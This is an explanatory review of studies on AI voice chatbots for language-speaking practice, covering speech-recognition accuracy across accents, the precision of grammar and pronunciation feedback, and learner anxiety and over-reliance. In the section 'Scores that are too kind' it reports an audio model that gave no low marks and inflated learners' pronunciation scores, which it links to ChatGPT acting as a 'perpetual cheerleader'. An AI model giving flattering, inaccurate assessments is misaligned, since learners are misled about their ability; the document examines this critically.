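Developers can build chatbots that ask for clarification more often. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 sessions in which 12 pupils aged 14 and 15, at an international school in central China, talked with a purpose-built voice chatbot. The sessions lasted 35 minutes and took place weekly during a ten-week programme. Two English teachers gave every turn one or two labels for its function, such as asking a question, agreeing or correcting a mistake. They assigned 6,957 labels, which researchers call dialogue acts.

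The chatbot asked for clarification 331 times, almost five times per session. Only 16 of its replies showed that it had misunderstood a pupil, though the teachers agreed only moderately on which replies did. So ChatGPT's tendency to continue without asking for clarification doesn't seem to be unavoidable in voice chatbots.

This chatbot still led the conversation. Its questions made up 31% of all the acts and its expressions of agreement or empathy another 19%, while pupils' responses made up 27%. The teenagers had the chance to ask questions too, but asked just 110 in 70 sessions. Waring, by contrast, found learners taking the initiative throughout the recordings.

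He and colleagues scored the pupils' speaking before and after the programme on vocabulary, sentence complexity, errors, speed and hesitation, and averaged the results. They then compared 35 sessions from the six pupils who improved most with 35 from the six who improved least.

| | High-gain pupils | Low-gain pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the pupils asked | 75 (2.1% of acts) | 35 (1.0%) |
| Times the pupils asked for clarification | 45 (1.3% of acts) | 83 (2.5%) |
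| Sessions in which the chatbot asked a question, the pupil responded and the chatbot prompted a correction | 28 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

A prompt here means signalling a mistake and leaving the pupil to fix it. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of prompts, recasts or explicit corrections, but more of the high-gain pupils' sessions included a prompt straight after an answer. This fits Swain's output hypothesis.

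He and colleagues call their findings exploratory, which is appropriate for a study of 12 pupils. The gap in questions was only 40 over the whole programme, and one pupil who asked seven extra questions in each of six sessions would account for all of it. They also tested this difference as if thousands of dialogue acts were separate pieces of evidence, although all of them came from the same 12 people.

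For the sequences, they used a better test, which shuffles whole pupils between the groups. There are 924 ways to divide 12 pupils into two groups of six, and the reported p-value of 0.005 means that only about five of those divisions would produce a gap this large. But the researchers had first searched 107 common sequences and kept the nine with the biggest differences, and they corrected for only nine tests. If the 107 sequences were independent and had no real connection to progress, about two searches in five would turn up a p-value this low. The sequences overlap heavily, so that figure is only a guide, but the result is much less surprising than the corrected p-value of 0.041 suggests.

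Even a difference that wasn't due to chance wouldn't show what caused the progress. Keener pupils might ask more questions and also study more at home. Pupils who gave longer answers would make more mistakes for the chatbot to prompt them to fix, so they might get more prompts because they were more willing to talk. Pupils who scored below their usual level on the first test would also tend to end up in the high-gain group, whatever happened in the sessions.

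Low-gain pupils asked what the chatbot meant almost twice as often, but this doesn't show that asking held them back. According to the interaction hypothesis, asking for clarification helps learners. These pupils most likely asked more because they understood less, and they might have learned even less if they hadn't asked. For such pupils, He and colleagues suggest a chatbot that responds to repeated requests by rephrasing, speaking more slowly or checking that they have understood.

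To find out whether prompts help, researchers would have to decide which pupils get them. They could randomly give some pupils a chatbot that asks them to fix their own mistakes and others a chatbot that supplies the correct form, then test everyone again several weeks after the last session.

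## Tests of how well chatbots hear and correct learners

Even a chatbot that handles English grammar perfectly can give bad feedback if it doesn't receive the words the learner said. In recent tests on recordings of real learners, most systems missed more than half of the mistakes, and about half of their corrections were wrong. Many of the tested models are out of date, and researchers usually tested one component rather than a whole conversation.

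### Four ways to get one sentence wrong

Suppose a Hindi speaker says "Yesterday I meet Anjali at a very old fort" and pronounces "very" as "wery". The only grammar mistake is "meet" for "met", and the name "Anjali" is correct. "Wery" is a common pronunciation in India that *Accent Vector* (2026) cites as a possible cause of recognition errors.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the learner might hear |
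|---|---|---|
| Mishearing correct speech | The recogniser writes "Angela" for "Anjali" | "How do you know Angela?" |
| Silently repairing a mistake | The recogniser writes "met" for "meet" | "What did you and Anjali talk about?" |
| Missing a mistake that was heard | The transcript has "meet", but the LLM doesn't correct it | "What did you and Anjali talk about?" |
| "Correcting" something acceptable | The pronunciation scorer marks "wery" as wrong | "Try 'very' again, with your teeth on your lip." |

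If a learner says "meet" instead of "met" and hears no correction, they can't tell whether the recogniser changed the word to "met" or the LLM received "meet" and didn't correct it. Telling the chatbot to correct every error may help in the second case, but it can't in the first, because the mistake never reaches the LLM.

A speech recognition error can also lead to a false correction. If the software mistakes the name of a learner's friend for "Angela", the chatbot might tell the learner how to pronounce "Angela".

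### Word error rate, precision and recall

Researchers usually measure recognition with the word error rate. They count the words that the recogniser replaced, left out or added, then divide by the number of words the speaker said. If the transcript reads "Yesterday I met Angela at a very old fort", two of the nine words are wrong:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{replaced} + \text{left out} + \text{added}}{\text{words spoken}} = \frac{2 + 0 + 0}{9} \approx 22\%$$

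Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

Word error rate treats the "Angela" and "met" errors alike, although the first confuses the conversation and the second hides a learner's mistake. It may not count the second at all, because researchers compare the recogniser's output with a transcript written by a person, and if that person also changed "meet" to "met", the output would look correct. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes, warns that a lower error rate doesn't necessarily make a transcript more useful for studying learners, and its human transcripts keep learners' non-standard forms.

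For corrections, researchers use precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's corrections that are right. Recall is the share of real mistakes that it catches. As a hypothetical example, suppose learners make 100 mistakes and a chatbot flags 80 things, of which 60 are real mistakes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{80} = 75\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

The learners receive 20 false corrections and are not told about 40 mistakes. A more cautious chatbot would usually make fewer false corrections but miss more mistakes.

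### Accents, names and children's voices

Speech recognisers can do far worse with accented speech than their advertised scores suggest. OpenAI's widely used Whisper Large gets about 3% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobook recordings. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found error rates on Nepali-accented English of 38% for Whisper Large and 55% for Whisper Small. The two tests use different texts and recordings, so accent may not explain the whole gap.

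Results also vary greatly between accents. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), models had average error rates as low as 12% to 18% on Kenyan and Ugandan English, but many exceeded 25% on West and North African accents. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe averaged 39%, ranging from 15% to 60% depending on the accent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22% and varied much less. Google has since replaced that model, and the test doesn't show how its successors perform.

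Newer recognisers still make more errors with some accents than with others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. On readings from *The Little Prince*, the average error rate was 26 percentage points higher for Vietnamese-accented speakers than for speakers of mainstream US English. The smallest average gap in any set was 9 points, between Irish and southern British English.

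The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. With just 16 systems, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in the others, but progress was clearly uneven. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, from Uganda, rose by 65 points between a Whisper model and a later one from Meta. A learner who switches to a newer app may therefore be misheard more often.

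Some results are more encouraging. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a newer recogniser from Nvidia and had a starting error rate of 6% on Indian-accented English. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems, including GPT-Live, and found about the same error rate on messages with a mostly South Asian accent as on the rest. Only 25 messages had that accent, 16 of them were recorded with a fan on, and the reader was deliberately mixing accents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well these systems recognise learners' speech.

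An average error rate can also hide errors in the words that matter most. "Angela" is only one error in nine words, but it changes who the conversation is about. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies report how often recognisers get names right. It also cites research in which Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words, such as hesitations and restarts. A chatbot that judges fluency from such a transcript will tend to overrate the learner.

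Children's speech is harder to recognise than adults'. *ChildVox* (2026) notes that studies consistently find recognisers trained on adults perform substantially worse on children. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates for one system of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5. On recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the rates were 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, and were highest for the youngest. Most chatbot users are older and speak straight into a device, so these figures probably overstate the errors they would encounter. Recognition is harder in noisy classrooms, like those in the Delhi school trial described later.

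### How many grammar mistakes systems catch

The most detailed test of spoken grammar correction used recordings from Linguaskill, a Cambridge English exam. In *End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), Qian, Ma and colleagues tested several systems on recordings of 271 speakers, from elementary to advanced. The speakers in the training and test recordings had about 30 first languages between them.

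The main design uses two versions of Whisper. One transcribes what the learner said, leaving out hesitations and false starts. The other writes a grammatically correct version of the same recording. The system compares the two texts and presents the differences as corrections.

Mishearing can therefore produce a false correction. Suppose the learner says "The cat rest on the mat". If the first version of Whisper writes "rat" and the second writes "cat", the system tells the learner to change "rat" to "cat", even though the learner said "cat".

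The last two columns below convert the precision and recall figures into corrections for every 100 real mistakes.

| System | Precision | Recall | Right corrections | Wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the speech, then corrects the text | 47% | 27% | 27 | 30 |
| Compares two versions of Whisper | 40% | 32% | 32 | 47 |
| The same, leaving out uncertain corrections | 52% | 25% | 25 | 23 |
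| Best version tested | 56% | 25% | 25 | 20 |

Even the best version missed three quarters of the mistakes, and nearly half of its corrections were wrong. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers counted a correction as right only if it matched a human annotator's. If the annotator changed "I go there when it rained" to "I went there", a system that chose "I was going there" would be marked wrong, even though both are acceptable.

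These systems also used an older version of Whisper, and none included a general-purpose LLM that could explain a rule. Current LLMs are probably better at spotting mistakes in a transcript. But Qian and colleagues warn that LLMs tend to rewrite whole sentences, which makes it hard for learners to see what they got wrong.

Chatbots may also detect a mistake and not mention it. *Customizing ChatGPT for Second Language Speaking Practice* (Meng, 2026) compared how four set-ups of ChatGPT responded to the same or similar answers to questions modelled on the IELTS speaking exam. It tested the cascaded Standard Voice Mode and the speech-to-speech Advanced Voice Mode, each with and without detailed instructions to act as a supportive language tutor.

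Only the customised versions corrected errors. Corrective feedback made up 22% of responses from the customised Standard version, which worked from a transcript, and 7.7% of responses from the customised Advanced version, which received the learner's voice. Emotional support made up about 42% of both versions' responses.

The result supports giving a chatbot explicit instructions, but it's weak evidence that cascades correct more. Meng calls the study a single-case pilot, and a different conversation might have reversed the ranking. The percentages also measure how much of the chatbot's speech was feedback, not how many mistakes it caught or whether the feedback was right. OpenAI has since replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live.

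### Finding mispronounced sounds

A better recogniser can make pronunciation feedback worse. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning*, using 900 recordings from L2-Arctic, a collection of English sentences read aloud by speakers of Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. Their version, L2-Arctic-plus, adds written explanations of each mispronunciation and advice on fixing it.

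In the cascaded systems, an LLM compared the written sentence with the speech recogniser's transcript and treated differences as possible mispronunciations. Other models received the audio directly. The table shows how well each system identified mispronounced words.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large and Llama 3.1 (cascade) | 53% | 8% |
| Whisper Small and Llama 3.1 (cascade) | 53% | 12% |
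| Wav2vec2 Base and Llama 3.1 (cascade) | 54% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 53% | 41% |
| Model trained by the researchers for this task | 49% | 88% |

Systems that used Whisper to transcribe speech for an LLM to check caught fewer mispronunciations with Whisper Large than with Whisper Small, probably because Whisper Large was better at working out the intended word. It would transcribe "wery" as "very", leaving no error in the text for the LLM to find. GPT-4o-Audio, which received the sound directly, caught more than twice as many mispronunciations as the best of these systems. The specially trained model caught most mispronunciations, but about half the words it flagged were pronounced correctly.

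GPT-4o-Audio is no longer current. In *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft's Azure pronunciation tool. They used sentences from L2-Arctic, single words that trained actors mispronounced on purpose, and recordings of Spanish-English bilingual children aged 3 to 7. A system got credit only if it identified which sound the speaker had actually made, so the scores aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues'.

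| Precision / recall | Learners reading sentences | Actors saying words | Children, mostly saying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 37% / 19% | 70% / 73% | 52% / 67% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 32% / 23% | 71% / 82% | 32% / 58% |
| Azure | 29% / 28% | 71% / 81% | 42% / 62% |
| People transcribing again | 45% / 40% | – | – |

When trained annotators transcribed 100 of the learners' recordings again, they often disagreed with the original transcribers. Some sounds fall between two categories, so people can reasonably transcribe them differently. Part of the models' poor performance with learners is therefore due to unreliable reference transcriptions. The actors' mistakes were deliberate and much clearer, but nearly 30% of the models' corrections were wrong.

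These models are among the newest tested on this task, but learners now talk to different ones in ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live. In the test, the models also had to write each sound as a symbol, which is a different task from coaching someone during a conversation.

### Why good speakers get more false corrections

Shi and colleagues also made artificial recordings that each contained one mispronounced sound, in a word, a sentence or a longer passage. Azure's recall stayed at about 80%, but its precision fell from 71% for words to 26% for sentences and 7% for passages.

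The share of correct sounds that Azure rejected less than doubled, from 5.6% to 9.9%. Most of the tenfold fall happened because a passage contains many more correct sounds to reject.

The same program can be fairly useful to a beginner and nearly useless to an advanced speaker. Suppose it catches 80% of mispronounced sounds and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A beginner who mispronounces 30 sounds out of 100 gets 24 right corrections and 7 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. An advanced speaker who mispronounces one sound in 100 gets, on average, 0.8 right corrections and 9.9 wrong ones, a precision of about 7%.

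Precision measured on one group of learners therefore won't apply to another. An app could reduce the problem by using a higher confidence threshold for correcting learners who rarely make mistakes.

### Scores that are too kind

Some systems give an overall mark instead of pointing out individual sounds. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by having it mark 5,000 English recordings by 250 Mandarin speakers. "Zero-shot" means the model had no special training for the task. It received each recording, the sentence the speaker was supposed to read and a description of what each score meant.

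The model's accuracy score was within two points of the experts' on a ten-point scale for 87% of recordings. But the experts gave most recordings high marks, so a program that gave every recording an 8 would have come within two points at least 83% of the time.

Experts gave 863 recordings 6 or less for accuracy, but the model gave none of them a score that low. Parikh and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may make them less likely to give low marks, which would fit Waring's description of ChatGPT as a "perpetual cheerleader". A shortage of badly pronounced speech in the training data could also explain the lack of low scores.

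Training a model on marked examples improves its scoring. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026), the same team trained Qwen2-Audio on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy scores for whole sentences had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the earlier test, no correlation was above about 0.2.

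The trained model was less reliable about details. Its scores had a correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.52 for words and 0.42 for individual sounds, compared with 0.61 for sounds from an older program built specifically for pronunciation. Its written explanations that mentioned a particular sound had almost no relationship to the experts' ratings (0.07). One explanation referred to a slight error in the second letter of "troops", which describes the word's spelling rather than its pronunciation.

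A learner could reasonably use such a model to get a rough idea of their level, but its advice on which sound to practise deserves much less trust. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models Alibaba has released since Qwen2-Audio, also struggled to identify mispronounced sounds without extra training.

### Whose English counts as correct

Every pronunciation test needs a standard. Shi and colleagues used the set of sounds in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which describes North American English. By that standard, saying "wery" for "very" is a mistake, and so is leaving out the "r" in "car", as a Londoner would.

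A different standard is intelligibility, or whether listeners understand the speaker. "A wery old fort" is easy to understand, but pronouncing "vine" as "wine" could cause confusion, at least for a listener who isn't used to Indian accents. This standard is harder to automate because intelligibility depends on the sentence and the listener, but it lets learners ignore features of their accent that cause no trouble.

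The choice is particularly important for speakers of established varieties such as Indian English. Many Indians use English throughout their education and careers, and their pronunciation follows regular, shared patterns. A chatbot that keeps correcting "wery" for "very" wastes their practice time and implies that they speak badly. It might also mark "prepone" as an error, though it is an ordinary word in India for moving a meeting earlier. Someone preparing for a job with American customers may well want to sound more American, but that should be their decision.

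Speech recognition also has a hidden standard. Metzger and colleagues argue that the tests developers choose act as an unofficial language policy. Every developer tested mainstream US English, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for the 16 systems used recordings meant to cover a range of accents. Developers will therefore notice before release if a new model gets worse at understanding Americans, but they may not notice if it gets worse at understanding speakers from Uganda.

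How well a speech recogniser understands a learner may not reliably show how well people would. *I Know You're Listening* (2025) changed the timing of a synthetic voice in a way that helped second-language listeners identify difficult words. The recogniser Whisper didn't improve in the same way, but made fewer errors when the whole recording was slower, which suggests that it relied on different cues from the human listeners. A learner who adjusts their speech until a chatbot understands it may therefore not become easier for people to understand.

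### Reducing false and missing corrections

A confidence threshold can prevent some false corrections by letting the system correct a learner only when its confidence is fairly high. In the grammar test by Qian and colleagues, a threshold removed about 24 wrong corrections for every 100 real mistakes, but also about 7 right ones. That seems worthwhile for a chatbot, since it is safer for learners to practise with one that misses some mistakes than with one that teaches them errors. A false correction does more harm when the learner believes it, and the next section looks at how much learners trust chatbots' feedback.

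Confidence thresholds work less well for accented speech, because recognisers can give high confidence scores to words they got wrong. On clear recordings of accented English, Peng and colleagues found that a confidence score flagged only 13% of the misrecognised words. A detector trained to spot recognition errors flagged 39% at the same false-alarm rate.

When the system built by Peng and colleagues detects a possible error, it estimates whether the cause is background noise, an unfamiliar word or missing speech. It may then prompt the speaker to repeat something in a quieter place or to spell a name. After up to three rounds of questions, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 4.72% on Indian-accented English and from 17.57% to 12.12% on noisy recordings of financial calls.

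In these tests, an LLM played the user and a speech synthesiser read its answers in a clear standard voice. When the researchers gave the synthetic voice the original speaker's accent, the Indian-English error rate fell only to 5.15%. Real learners may have more trouble, since some can't spell the word they want in English. But a question like "Who did you meet?" gives the learner a reason to repeat the name more clearly, and according to the interaction hypothesis, this kind of exchange helps people learn a language.

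Feedback is easier to get right when the system is given the words the learner is trying to say. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested recognisers on 1,550 recordings of Dutch children and accepted a transcript only if it matched the text the child was supposed to say. Of the 651 accepted transcripts, 640 (98%) were correct, but more than half of the recordings had no accepted transcript. The approach could work for reading aloud in English, but not for open conversation, where there is no set text to match.

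Narrow exercises can also make pronunciation feedback more accurate. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on synthetic examples of common mistakes, and the model reached 87% precision and 94% recall on the actors' recordings. The training examples contained the same words and mistakes as the test, so the model would probably do worse on unfamiliar material, though this matters less for an app that drills a fixed list of words. With the children, precision was only 55%, even after the researchers added examples of the children's types of mistake.

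There is less evidence for scoring that tolerates accent differences. Shi and colleagues think instructions could adapt speech models to different standards of correct pronunciation, but they didn't test this. Most research on accents is about improving recognition instead. For example, *Beyond WER* cites a study in which adding a separate component for each accent worked better than training one model on all of them.

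Better recognition would help with "Anjali", but it would also hide more pronunciation mistakes, as Liu and colleagues found with Whisper. To understand learners and still catch their mistakes, an app would need one program to work out what the learner meant and another to judge the sounds. The second program could accept "wery" from a learner who has chosen Indian English as their target, and still point out a vowel that makes "ship" sound like "sheep".

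## Surveys and interviews on confidence and over-reliance

Learners who often practise speaking with AI tend to be less anxious about speaking English and more willing to speak it with other people. One-time surveys can't show that the practice caused this, because confident people may be more willing to speak with both chatbots and strangers. There is even less evidence on over-reliance, which means depending on a chatbot in a way that leads to wrong beliefs, weaker unaided speech or less practice with people.

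### Readiness to speak with people

Wang and Li surveyed 708 adults once, online and anonymously, about how willing they were to speak English with teachers, classmates and less familiar people. They left AI out of these questions because a learner could come to enjoy talking to a phone and still avoid English-speaking colleagues. About 78% of the respondents were women, and most were undergraduates or vocational-college students.

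Participants reported how many spoken sessions they had with AI in the past four weeks, how long these lasted in total, and on how many days they practised. Typed chats and only listening to AI didn't count. Wang and Li scored each answer from 0 to 5 and averaged the three scores. Other questions measured speaking anxiety and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can manage a particular task.

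AI practice had a correlation of 0.38 with willingness to speak to people and −0.42 with anxiety. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who practises with AI more than average has about a 63% chance of being more willing than average to speak to people, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

When Wang and Li adjusted for anxiety, the link between practice and willingness to speak shrank by about a third. This could be because practice calmed learners and made them more willing to speak, but the result would look the same if calmer people were more willing both to practise and to speak.

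A survey can find a link between chatbot use and willingness to speak to people even when the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 100 keen learners and 100 reluctant ones take part. Among the keen learners, 80 use a chatbot, and 70% of both users and non-users are willing to speak to people. Among the reluctant learners, 40 use one, and 30% of both users and non-users are willing. Overall, 57% of chatbot users are willing, compared with 40% of non-users.

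Wang and Li adjusted for gender and education, which made almost no difference. They didn't test participants' English or adjust for how often participants already spoke it with others. Both English ability and how often people spoke it could affect willingness and AI use.

The participants were also fairly regular users. Their average practice score was 3.7 out of 5, roughly equivalent to 10 to 19 sessions on 8 to 12 different days, for a total of one to two hours. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who tried a chatbot and gave up.

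The link between anxiety and willingness to speak varied with learners' self-efficacy. More anxious learners were clearly less willing to speak if their self-efficacy was low, but slightly more willing if it was very high. Wang and Li suggest that a confident learner might experience nerves as alertness, but only 55 people were in the range where the link became positive, and they treat the result with caution.

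### Preparing for an imagined discussion

In their second study, Wang and Li asked 726 students to imagine a five-minute English discussion with two other students the following week, after ten minutes of preparation. Some imagined preparing with an AI voice assistant that answered them, asked follow-up questions and gave brief feedback. Others imagined using a phone that could only record and replay their voice. In half the scenarios of each type, the discussion would count towards the course grade. The students then rated how anxious they would feel, how willing they would be to take part and how early they would want to speak.

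| Imagined preparation | Discussion graded? | Anxiety | Willingness to take part | Wish to speak early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | No | 2.70 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| AI assistant | Yes | 2.95 | 3.55 | 3.25 |
| Phone recording | No | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.14 |
| Phone recording | Yes | 4.05 | 2.50 | 2.95 |

Students who imagined preparing with AI expected to be less anxious and more willing to take part in a discussion. Grading hardly affected their willingness, but it made them less keen to speak early. Someone who has rehearsed with a chatbot may therefore feel ready to join a graded discussion but still not want to speak first.

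The comparison favours the AI assistant because, unlike the recorder, it could hold a conversation. Students might have found a classmate who asked questions and gave feedback just as helpful. Nobody in the study practised or took part in a discussion, so the answers describe what students think would help them.

The average student also took only 85 seconds to read the scenario and answer at least 23 questions, which is less than four seconds per question even if reading the scenario took no time. Each version of the scenario had its own survey link, and Wang and Li didn't randomly assign individual students to the links.

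The averages look odd too. Wang and Li report 16 group averages for anxiety, willingness, how interactive the tool seemed and how much pressure students felt from being assessed. All 16 are multiples of 0.05, when only about one in five would be by chance. Other averages in the same table don't show this pattern. The paper doesn't explain it, and the data are available only on request. Until someone checks them, the scenario results deserve little weight.

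### Changes over a semester

Following learners over time gives better evidence than a single survey, because researchers can see who changed. Miao and Hu followed two existing classes for 16 weeks, with 69 Chinese university students who were beginners in Spanish, not English. One class spent about ten minutes of each weekly lesson talking to TalkPal AI, a language-practice app, while the other did ordinary speaking activities. Students rated their feelings from 1 to 5 in weeks 4, 10 and 16.

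| | Week 4 | Week 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to speak, AI class | 3.32 | 3.68 |
| Willingness to speak, ordinary class | 3.15 | 3.32 |
| Anxiety, AI class | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Anxiety, ordinary class | 2.87 | 2.90 |

At the end, the AI class was significantly more willing to speak than the other class (p = 0.039). But almost half of that gap already existed in week 4, and the difference between the classes' gains wasn't significant (p = 0.085). The difference in anxiety wasn't significant either. Boredom showed the clearest change, falling significantly more in the AI class.

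Even the willingness result may have little to do with willingness to talk to people, because the questionnaire covered speaking activities in class, which for the AI class included talking to the app. It is also unclear when the practice began. Miao and Hu treat the week 4 questionnaire as a measurement from before the AI practice, but they count 32 practice sessions at two per week, which would fill all 16 weeks. If practice began in week 1, the first questionnaire missed any early change.

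Miao and Hu's interviews help explain why anxiety barely changed. One student found the AI fun and less stressful but still worried about the oral exam. This fits the prediction that learners' anxiety falls first when they talk to the machine and last when they talk to a stranger who is grading them.

Jia, Chen and Wang (2026), in *AI-Mediated Informal Digital Learning of English for Speaking Development*, found that anxiety fell much more among students who practised with a chatbot than among those who didn't. The study covered 89 Chinese students of English. For 12 weeks, 45 of them talked to ChatGPT's voice mode outside class for 15 minutes twice a week, while the other 44 spent about the same time on pair discussions and role-plays. On an 18-question anxiety scale, the chatbot group's average fell from 60.1 to 45.4 and the other group's fell from 60.7 to 57.9, which left the groups almost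 two standard deviations apart.

The chatbot group also did far better on a speaking test, with an effect size of 2.22. That is twice the effect Nguyen reported in Vietnam, with about a sixth of the practice. It would put the average chatbot user ahead of about 99% of the comparison group after six hours of conversation. Jia and colleagues didn't randomly assign individual students, and they don't say whether the raters knew which group each student was in. Some of the improvement may be real, but an effect this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

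### What learners value and what worries them

For *The Efficacy of ChatGPT “Voice” Mode in AI-Assisted Language Learning*, Mai, Nguyễn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 second-year English majors at Saigon University in Vietnam. The students liked being able to practise at any time, without paying a tutor or waiting for a teacher. Several felt less nervous talking to ChatGPT than to people, and one suggested that shy friends could use it to build confidence before talking to someone face to face.

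Their complaints were mostly about feedback. One student got the same comments after changing an answer, "like a pre-written script". Others found the pronunciation feedback inaccurate or thought their scores were unstable. Another student couldn't check for mistakes because ChatGPT didn't keep a recording. These students noticed poor feedback, but a repeated comment is easier to spot than a false grammar correction.

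Mai and colleagues list over-reliance as one of their main findings, but the evidence comes mostly from one student, who said other learners were "gradually losing their conscious ability to think and form their own words". A second student recommended using AI for the right purposes. No student quoted in the paper says they are losing this ability themselves.

Aldamen, Almashour and colleagues (2026) collected more detailed accounts in Jordan for *AI as a reflective partner in EFL speaking*. In their study, 25 English majors talked to ChatGPT for about 20 minutes a week over 12 weeks. The students also kept journals, gave interviews and saved transcripts of their conversations. They began each session by instructing ChatGPT in writing to be supportive, avoid judging them and ask twice about their feelings or progress.

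At first, some learners were afraid that even the AI would judge their English. One student was then surprised that it waited without interrupting, which was partly because learners pressed "Send" to end each turn. A student who had grown more comfortable said, "My grammar is not perfect, but I feel okay to speak." For someone who used to stay silent, that is a benefit even if their grammar hasn't improved.

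Another student felt safe because every session had the same structure. By the end of the semester, though, one of Miao and Hu's interviewees could guess what the AI would say and felt that it was "a real robot". Learners may therefore need more surprises as their confidence grows, which would also prepare them better for talking to people.

These interviews can't show how common these views are. The 15 students in Vietnam volunteered from a class of 61, and any classmates who disliked the chatbot and stopped using it could be among the 46 who didn't take part. In Jordan, 25 students from a class of 60 met the entry requirements and agreed to join. The main researcher had designed the programme and taught their course, so the students may have hesitated to criticise it. Aldamen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about imagined future selves also encouraged the kind of answers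 they report.

### What over-reliance would look like

Over-reliance on a chatbot could mean that learners accept its wrong corrections, speak worse without it, talk to it instead of people, or stop practising when they lose access to it. These problems need different tests because a learner can have one without another. For example, a learner who believes every false correction might still speak to people daily.

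Asking students broadly about their ChatGPT use won't settle whether it builds confidence or leads to over-reliance, as one survey shows. *ChatGPT use and learner autonomy among EFL university students* (Alsuwaylim, Alshehri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 852 students once, at three Egyptian universities. Students who used ChatGPT more tended to have lower speaking anxiety (a correlation of −0.36) and more autonomy, or ability to direct their own learning (0.34). The link with autonomy seems at first to be evidence against over-reliance, since a dependent learner should be less autonomous.

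But the questions about ChatGPT covered writing help, academic tasks, and reliance and trust, not speaking practice. Because the total for "use" includes the questions on reliance, a student who often drafts essays with ChatGPT could get the same score as one who trusts it blindly. The paper doesn't report how reliance alone was related to autonomy. It also lists 42% of the students under French instead of English, without explaining how they fit into a study of English learners.

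Students' total autonomy scores had a standard deviation of about 10.5, lower than the 12 expected if the scale's four parts were unrelated. Students who scored high on some parts must therefore have tended to score low on others, which makes the total hard to interpret.

### Believing wrong corrections

None of these studies tested whether learners accept false corrections. Alsuwaylim and colleagues came closest, with four questions on reliance and trust. The average answer was about 3.2 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Students who trust ChatGPT with an essay may trust it more or less when it corrects their speech.

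Trusting corrections is most harmful when learners can't tell good ones from bad ones. A learner who accepted every correction from the best grammar system Qian and colleagues tested would take in almost as many errors as improvements. Beginners, who have the most to gain from corrections, are probably also the least able to spot false ones.

The student who asked ChatGPT about "Fortnight" briefly doubted a song title that was correct. To find out how often learners come to doubt correct grammar, researchers could mix deliberate errors into a chatbot's corrections and record which ones learners accept. They could test learners on the same sentences a week later, before telling them which corrections were false. The later test is needed because a learner may say "OK" to a chatbot just to move on, without having learned the mistake.

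### Speaking without the chatbot

There is more evidence on whether learners who practise with a chatbot speak worse without it, because most of the experiments described earlier tested them without one. The chatbot groups usually did better than the comparison groups. In Jia and colleagues' study, students spoke face to face with an examiner and classmates, and the chatbot group was still well ahead ten weeks after practice ended. The size of that lead is doubtful, but none of these experiments suggests that ordinary conversation with a chatbot weakens unaided speech.

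An experiment in school mathematics shows how AI help can do that. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in a scientific journal in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied high-school pupils who used AI while practising. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study was a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

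One group had a version of ChatGPT that would give answers. Another had a tutoring version that gave hints without directly revealing the answer, and a third worked without AI. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
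|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | About the same |

Suppose a pupil without AI solves 10 practice problems and then gets 60 marks on the test. By these figures, a similar pupil with ChatGPT would solve about 15 problems and get 50 marks. A pupil with the tutoring version would solve the most problems, about 23, but would still get 60 marks, the same as the pupil without AI.

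An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used ChatGPT as a "crutch". They could get an answer without working it out, so they practised the mathematics less. Similarly, a learner's performance with help from a language app may be a poor guide to what they can do alone. A rising score in the app could come from better English or from more help.

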